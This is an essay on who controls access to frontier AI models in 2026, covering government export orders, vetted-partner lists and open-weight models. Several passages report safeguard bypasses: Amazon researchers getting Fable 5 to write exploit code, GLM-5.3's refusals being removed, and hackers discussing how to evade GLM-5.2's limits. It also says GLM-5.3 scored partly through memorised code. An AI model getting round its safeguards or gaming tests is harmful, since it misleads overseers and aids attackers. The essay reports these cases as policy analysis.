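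The developer should give reasons to anyone it refuses. A hospital refused because it lacks secure logins can fix the problem only if it is told. The developer could leave out details that would help an impostor pass, but it should keep a full record of approvals and refusals. An outside reviewer could then check whether investors and existing customers were approved more often than similar applicants with no ties to the developer.

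Applicants also need a way to appeal to someone who does not work for the developer or profit from the sale. Appeals should be quick, because if rivals catch up in 6 to 12 months, a three-month appeal uses up a quarter to half of the advantage the applicant is asking for. During the appeal, the developer could scan the applicant's code and share the results, as Claude Security already does for paying customers, without giving the applicant access to the model.

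Each approval should expire, so that the developer has to check again after a company changes owners or loses its security staff. American laboratories' approvals to handle dangerous pathogens last three years, which would be too long for models that developers replace within months. The restriction should also have an end date, which the developer could extend only by showing an outside body that the model is still dangerous and that nothing comparable is freely available. A developer can easily let its own deadline slip. In November, when Anthropic shortened its deadlines for publishing flaws, it disclosed that some serious flaws had passed the old 90-day limit unpublished, and it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days.

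## The US government's role in deciding access in 2026

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview in April 2026. By late June, it needed the US government's approval before American organisations could use the successor model, and many of its foreign partners were still waiting. Congress had passed no law giving the government this role. Officials acquired it through an export order and requests that companies were reluctant to refuse, after a dispute had shown how damaging a refusal could be.

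### The Pentagon and the limits on Claude

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but they then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

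In February 2026, President Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply-chain risk, a label officials had traditionally used against hostile or compromised suppliers. A day after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI signed its own contract to supply classified systems, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank.

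The Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's action and in August ruled it unlawful. She found that officials wanted to make an example of the company for criticising them and had no articulable basis for believing that it would sabotage its model (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

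On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions but held that the law did not require a bad motive. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the Pentagon could reasonably fear that it would alter the model to block work the Pentagon considered authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes.

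The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, though other agencies may still buy it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggested that the government could now use the same law against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs.

The label did not give the Pentagon control over Claude, and Anthropic kept its limits but lost much of its military business. Accepting that loss is better evidence of commitment than an untested promise. But the ruling also makes such promises more expensive for every developer that sells to the military.

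### The White House objects to a longer list

In late April, a few weeks after launching Mythos Preview, Anthropic wanted to let 120 organisations use it instead of about 50. The White House was against this, according to an unnamed official cited by the Wall Street Journal. One reason was the risk of misuse. The other was that Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve more customers without slowing the service to the government, including the NSA, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*.

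The second reason was that the government was a customer as well as an overseer, and customers benefit when fewer people share a scarce service. This had little to do with keeping a dangerous tool from criminals. The White House was also drafting a measure to let agencies work around the Pentagon's label and use Mythos themselves.

Anthropic announced a larger expansion on 2 June. The same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set out how the government could take part in decisions about access.

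### What the executive order says

The order, printed in full in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

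The order also asks officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer drawing up its own list can easily miss such organisations.

One clause says that the order does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully require such licences without using an existing statute, which the order did not do, or getting a new one from Congress. Ten days later, the Commerce Department turned to an existing law.

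### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released the public Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*.

The Commerce Department regulates exports of dual-use goods, software and technology, and can tell a company by letter that it needs a licence. Under the "deemed export" rule, a firm that gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineering firm in San Francisco may need a licence to show a design to one of its own foreign employees. The rule exempts permanent residents, but the directive, as Anthropic quoted it, had no such exception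 and expressly covered the company's foreign staff.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Export controls also fit structured access poorly, because users of Fable 5 never received its weights, and the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that letting customers run software on a remote server did not by itself export the software.

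Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available, but businesses had to find every internal tool that sent requests to Fable 5, including tools that had switched to the newest model automatically.

### How dangerous was the flaw?

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's investors, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Officials feared that hostile users could do the same. The concern was reasonable in principle, because Fable 5 differed from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards, and Anthropic had said it was probably impossible to build safeguards that nobody could get around.

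Anthropic disputed the seriousness of this case. It said in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only spoken evidence. The company later tested other models, including weaker ones of its own and a Chinese one. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tried could write the same demonstration. These are the company's own tests, but if they are right, the marginal risk was close to zero.

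The directive's treatment of Mythos 5 is harder to defend. Mythos 5 users already had a model without most of Fable 5's safeguards, so a way around those safeguards gave them nothing new. The suspension took a defensive tool away from organisations Anthropic had vetted, and Fable 5's alleged weakness had no bearing on whether those organisations were trustworthy.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its other American and foreign partners.

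Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless programming requests, so the settlement inconvenienced honest users. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, the company promised officials expanded access before release, staff to help with testing, and computing power. It also promised to share its reports on attackers with officials before publishing them.

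Some of these promises extended work Anthropic was already doing, and early testing by a competent outsider is useful. But Anthropic made them while the government was keeping the company's best products off the market. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove pointed out that open hostility from the administration could have obstructed the sale.

Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, also began drafting a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. It would score how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. If officials and companies had agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have argued about the same facts. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have scored low on how much it added to existing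 tools.

### OpenAI limits a model on request

The government restricted OpenAI's next model through a request, without a formal order. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman called the limited launch "bad news". The company said it did not think such a process should become the long-term default, according to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm. The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later.

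OpenAI could formally have refused the request, but the government had just switched off a competitor's best models, so OpenAI had reason to cooperate whatever it thought of the request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, which usually favours light regulation, concluded that the voluntary programme was in fact an involuntary system of prior approval. The Center for American Progress, from the other side of politics, reached the same conclusion.

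### Gold Eagle

On 14 July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the executive order had called for. The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it with companies that officials declined to name. It is meant to keep organisations from scanning for the same software flaws, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which to fix first, according to Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. This could ease the backlog of checks and repairs that held back Glasswing.

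A clearinghouse that collects unrepaired flaws from many companies is also a valuable target for attackers. The order gave the NSA, which had kept the EternalBlue flaw secret, a role in setting up the clearinghouse. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) noted that the announcement did not say how long participants would keep findings to themselves, or whether software companies could warn customers outside the programme. Without a disclosure deadline, outsiders cannot tell whether an agency is keeping a flaw secret while it is repaired or in order to exploit it.

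### Who approves the partner lists?

Three days after the launch, CNBC cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the latest frontier models. ChinaTechNews reprinted the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists would need explicit government approval, and one source said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of that approval. A White House official replied that the government did not approve AI releases and that participation was voluntary.

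The official's statement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it had restored Mythos 5 after government approval. However, that approval came under an export order that had since ended. CNBC's sources may also have confused two programmes. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* explained that the clearinghouse is legally separate from the framework for reviewing models and choosing partners.

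That framework should have settled the question, but when officials said in early August that they had finished it, the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, and outsiders did not know whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent.

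Public evidence shows more government involvement than the White House admitted, but does not confirm everything CNBC's sources claimed. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 in June, received the names of GPT-5.6's first users, and now works with Anthropic to review applicants for the least restricted tier of the company's cyber programme. No published rule requires a developer to get approval for its whole list of users, or specifies what would happen if the developer went ahead without approval.

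### The accord and the new AI post

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point agreement with the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described it as a continuation of self-regulation, built on independent audits and internal controls. In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The post gives the government more capacity to oversee AI companies, but that oversight is not independent of the president, who can dismiss an intelligence director at will.

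The accord gained some deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies. Each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures concern how companies control their models, so they would not show whether the government had chosen the users fairly.

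### Allies and foreign customers

The June directive did not distinguish allies from adversaries, so it treated a British hospital the same as a Chinese intelligence agency. Every foreign organisation using Fable 5 lost access to it overnight because of an American decision it could neither vote on nor appeal.

Leaders of the G7 countries met Trump and the heads of several AI companies in France a few days later but did not discuss the directive, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that such restrictions encourage other countries to build their own models or adopt freely downloadable ones, many of them Chinese. The European Commission had just announced measures to reduce technological dependence, and a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" British model.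 Both projects would have had supporters without the directive, but it gave those supporters a good example to cite.

A supplier's promises give a foreign customer little protection. Microsoft has pledged to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Anthropic, facing an order that took effect immediately, complied first and negotiated afterwards. Even if a company sued and won, its customers might be without service while the case continued.

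### Does an election make a custodian trustworthy?

There is a good case for giving the government this power. Nobody elected Anthropic or OpenAI, and either may favour its own customers and investors. Voters can replace a government, and its intelligence agencies may know about threats that a company cannot see. Governments have long controlled nuclear exports for similar reasons. Some of the framework's critics accept much of this. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) considers security review before release reasonable in principle, and the Center for American Progress thinks the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent statutory process.

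The power, though, belongs to whoever is in office. The Center for American Progress gave the example of a president who secretly lets one party's national committee use a new model before an election and refuses the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders could not easily find out because the lists and criteria are secret. A president could also delay approval for a company he disliked while approving its competitor.

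Judge Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for its criticism, so this worry is more than hypothetical. Her ruling does not prove that the June directive was also a punishment. The ruling concerned military contracts, Amazon's report gave officials a separate reason to act, and officials restrained OpenAI too. Inexperience may explain much of what happened. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said officials had dismissed the risks and so had not hired the necessary experts, leaving an "almost vibes-based system" for approvals, according to PYMNTS.

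Elections are also slow compared with AI, since a president serves for four years and developers replace their models within months. Within ten days, the same administration went from disclaiming mandatory licences to shutting off two models. The case for elected control would be much stronger if Congress had voted for this system and the public could read its rules. As things stand, the government in 2026 looks more like another custodian the public has to trust than a solution to the trusted-custodian problem.

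### Putting the power into law

De Mooy proposed judging any framework by five questions. The executive order and later reporting answered them only partly.

| Question | What was public by mid-October 2026 |
|---|---|
| What makes a model subject to review? | A classified test of hacking ability, with the final decision made by the NSA's director |
| How long can a review last? | Up to 30 days, with no published rule for extensions |
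| Who gets early access? | Partners chosen jointly by developers and officials, on unpublished criteria |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No appeal in the order, which creates no enforceable rights |
| What will the public learn? | No reporting duty in the order, and a secret framework |

She would keep the detailed tests classified but publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, much as published export rules have specified the strength of encryption they cover. If the time ran out, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. Developers would receive written explanations and could appeal to a different authority. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, for how long and with what result.

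If developers can release a model by default when the review deadline passes, they could release a dangerous one while testers are short of staff or have found something they do not yet understand. But without such a default, officials could block a model indefinitely by never finishing the review. A short extension, which officials could get only by publishing their reasons, would reduce both risks.

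The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It described two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these issues. The Center wants these safeguards to apply whichever legal power the president uses. Otherwise, a president could avoid them by sending another letter like Lutnick's, because the export control law of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual form of court review.

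The history of financial custody suggests that formal rules are harder to reverse than informal guidance, though a later Congress could weaken a statute, and a statute would not guarantee good decisions. A company with a right of appeal would have less reason to accept whatever officials ask. A statute would also spare companies from negotiating with the government one at a time, and RUSI considers such separate negotiations the main way a government could capture them.

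American legislation would still leave foreign governments dependent on American decisions. RUSI therefore proposes standards that several countries could share, beginning with published criteria for what triggers a review and what makes a partner "trusted". It cites the European Union's AI Act, which gives officials a published legal basis for demanding access to a model. Other countries could copy such rules but could not use them to make an American company restore a model that the US government had ordered it to withdraw.

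## Open-weight AI models

The June directive that took Fable 5 away from its users worked because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled. Nobody can shut off an open-weight model this way, because its users have their own copies. This gave foreign organisations that had lost Fable 5 overnight a good reason to prefer open-weight models. It also means neither the developer nor a government can cut off a user who turns out to be a criminal.

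### What a download allows

A hospital can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending patients' records to anyone. It can retrain the model on its own cases and keep the same version for years, whereas a provider can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. Some safety research also requires the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026.

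Anyone who runs an open-weight model also takes over the provider's duties. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, an organisation that runs GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has to manage its own logging, monitoring and access controls. Criminals have no reason to do this, even if a careful bank may do it well.

The provider of a hosted model can screen requests and ban accounts, but a downloaded copy's only safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and found that it could still do most of its normal tasks.

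Developers can make a safeguard harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with text related to biological threats. Their models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, but could still use dangerous information that a user put in the prompt. The method is less suited to preventing hacking, because a model's skill at finding software flaws comes largely from its skill at programming, which developers want to keep.

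Z.ai kept control of GLM-5.3 only briefly. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also said it would limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users, CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported. It can enforce that limit on its own service but not on copies of the model that others run.

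### How far open models trail closed ones

How long a restriction on a model stays useful depends on how soon people can download an equally good one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months in an earlier study of January 2023 to October 2025.

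Epoch AI used a generous definition of catching up. It recalculated the scores many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI had required a higher score outright, the average gap would have been six months.

Even a six-month estimate of the gap may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it warns that private testers often run open models through outside hosts, which may make them look worse than they are.

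Other measurements from 2026 range more widely. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that, on a different index, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind. The choice of tests and models explains much of this spread, so a range of three to eight months is safer than any single figure.

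To test hacking ability, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and CAISI (2026) reached the same conclusion in its own tests. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

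AISI considered the network attacks weaker evidence, because it had fewer networks than short tasks and could not tell from the results alone why a model had stalled. The networks also lacked the active defenders that a well-defended real network would have. AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched all came out before Mythos Preview, which was a larger jump, so the result was no basis for predicting how long open developers would take to match it.

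Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.3 were among the leading open models in late 2026. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged both capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports joint tests of the model's hacking skills by the British and American institutes. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which the best models achieved for 20 flaws on average.

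GLM-5.3 came closer to the closed models. Kumari reported that in Anthropic's tests, it built complete exploits for browser flaws in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, says that openly available models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of free models.

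The security company Irregular also got its strongest result for an open model from GLM-5.3, which completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). But in separate tests of finding flaws in open-source code, code memorized during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model may therefore be worse at finding flaws in code it has never seen. Irregular had noticed the same problem in closed models.

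The latest measurement is less alarming than Anthropic's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October, found that GLM-5.3 was the best open model on Epoch AI's index of hacking skills and matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that level dates from January or February, before Mythos Preview.

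### What a few months are worth

If Anthropic's comparison is right, defenders in Project Glasswing had Mythos Preview for just under five months before anyone could download a similar model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to need another 6 to 12 months. A flaw that a partner found in the third month and took 90 days to repair would still have been unpatched when GLM-5.3 came out. Most of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software were still unpatched in November.

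Publishing a security fix can also help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw was. Firefox's source code is public, so attackers can see a fix before users receive the update. According to a report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to install updates faster as well as write them faster. A developer's blog post, *a year to fix security*, described deploying the fixes as the remaining hard part.

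Restricting access can still be useful after open models catch up with the original restricted model, because closed developers keep improving their own. When GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic's partners were using Mythos 5. CNA reported that, by Z.ai's own unverified figures, GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at identifying flaws but scored only 54.4% on turning them into attacks, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. If closed developers keep their lead and the vetting works, attackers who depend on open models will stay several months behind vetted defenders, but so will defenders who never pass the vetting.

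### Marginal risk

Comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5 does not show how much harm its release adds. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for judging marginal risk:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
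4. Look for evidence that open models make it worse.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They found that most earlier studies had skipped some of these steps. For example, a study might show that a model can explain how to make a pathogen without checking whether a search engine turns up an equally good explanation. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automatically finding software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The first judgement may have been right in 2024, but 2026 models are much better at hacking, so that risk needs to be reassessed.

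The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, also used marginal risk in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restricting them later. It recommended that the government gather evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. CAISI's tests of Chinese models are this kind of monitoring, but American officials can't order a Chinese company to withhold its weights. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models reportedly didn't cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

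OpenAI applied similar reasoning before it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers retrained the model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still less capable than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

This test's weakness is that every release raises the baseline for the next one. If each of ten releases increases a danger by 10%, every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but together the ten make the danger about 2.6 times as great. A regulator therefore also needs a limit on the total risk.

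### Documented harm and benefit

Sexual images are the clearest case of harm. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to imitate particular individuals, 96% of them women. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times. Closed services can cause this kind of harm too. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's hosted chatbot, to make sexualised images of real women and children on a large scale. But xAI could restrict Grok after the outcry, while nobody can recall a model that users have already downloaded.

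Hackers have also used open-weight models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team reported malicious software that sent requests to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and ran the commands the model wrote. The team linked the software, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The software reached the model through a service on Hugging Face, so in this case a host could have cut off access. A year later, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's limits, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). These discussions don't show that the hackers carried out attacks with the model.

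Closed models have also been seriously misused. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, a few of them successfully. Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts because it could see how people were using its service. Nobody can monitor a privately run copy of an open model this way, so a count of known incidents probably makes open models look safer than they are.

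The benefits are just as hard to count. The Next Web reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. The networking company Cisco has released open-weight models, called Antares, that look for flaws in code. Soligo, Turner and colleagues used an open model for safety research in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which studied why a model trained to give bad medical advice also starts behaving badly in unrelated conversations. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied the change, and could reduce the bad behaviour by suppressing it. Outsiders could not have done this through an ordinary hosted service.

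These examples don't show whether open-weight models do more harm than good. Download counts don't show what people did with a model, or whether they would have used a closed one instead. The hacking tests measure only what a model can do in a laboratory. In a real attack, the victim may never learn which model the attacker used.

### Open models need custodians too

People can keep a model they have downloaded, but its developer still decides whether to release the next one. Meta used to be the best-known supporter of open weights. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that Meta lost little by giving its models away because selling access to them was not its business. Even then, Meta's licence for Llama 2 required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission to use it.

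In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open. Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, was closed when it came out in April 2026, and Epoch AI lists it as available only through an API. In August, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026). Meta could therefore switch between open and closed releases as its interests changed.

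Programmers who had built on Llama kept their copies, but old models fall behind quickly. Llama 2's largest version scores 113 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026. Alibaba also chooses case by case, publishing the weights of many Qwen models but offering others, including Qwen3-Max, only as a service. Since several of the leading open models come from Chinese companies, a change in Chinese government policy could cut off much of the supply.

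Many users also depend on someone else's computers. GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version of Z.ai's model, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Even if each parameter took only half a byte, the weights would fill 160 gigabytes, five times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. Most people would have to rent computers or use a hosted copy, and a cloud company could refuse to serve them. The supply of chips is even more concentrated, since Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. But capable models keep getting smaller. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models that fit on consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

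The owners of computers and chips can hinder a large project more easily than a small crime. One long attempt on AISI's simulated network with GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46 at list prices. A know-your-customer check aimed at people who rent enough computing to train a leading model would not detect such a small purchase.

Websites that distribute models can also limit access to them. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive forum. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned content that imitated real people, under pressure from payment companies. In both cases, an unelected company made harmful models harder to find, although people who already had copies could keep them or post them elsewhere.

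### Resilience and its critics

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for living with widely available AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argued that governments can't reliably stop capable models from spreading, because the knowledge needed to build them is widespread and the cost keeps falling. In their view, trying to stop the spread would concentrate the technology in a few companies, a danger Howard had also stressed. It would also make society more fragile, because many people would depend on the same few models and safeguards.

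They preferred resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so it can cope with misuse from any source. They pointed out that a model asked to write a persuasive email often can't tell whether the sender is a marketer or a swindler. An email provider is better placed to stop the fraud because it can see suspicious links and thousands of identical messages. Screening DNA orders is a defence of the same kind.

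Open models can contribute to these defences. According to CNA, Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced tools, rather than a few closed providers controlling them. Many such teams would never get onto a list like Glasswing's. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more.

Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, calls that overstated. He told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Scott Alexander's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) disputed Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI would take decades to spread through the economy, leaving time to adapt. He replied that people were already adopting it much faster.

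Resilience is more promising in software than in biology. Once someone has written a software patch, copying it takes almost no effort, and a computer can install it overnight. A vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and people may die in the meantime. An open model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus would therefore be much harder to justify than one that finds software flaws, even if both helped defenders.

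Even for software, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives a developer little reason to publish a dangerous model before defenders have had time to use it. Z.ai accepted that defenders need this time when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, but many organisations need longer than that to install an update.
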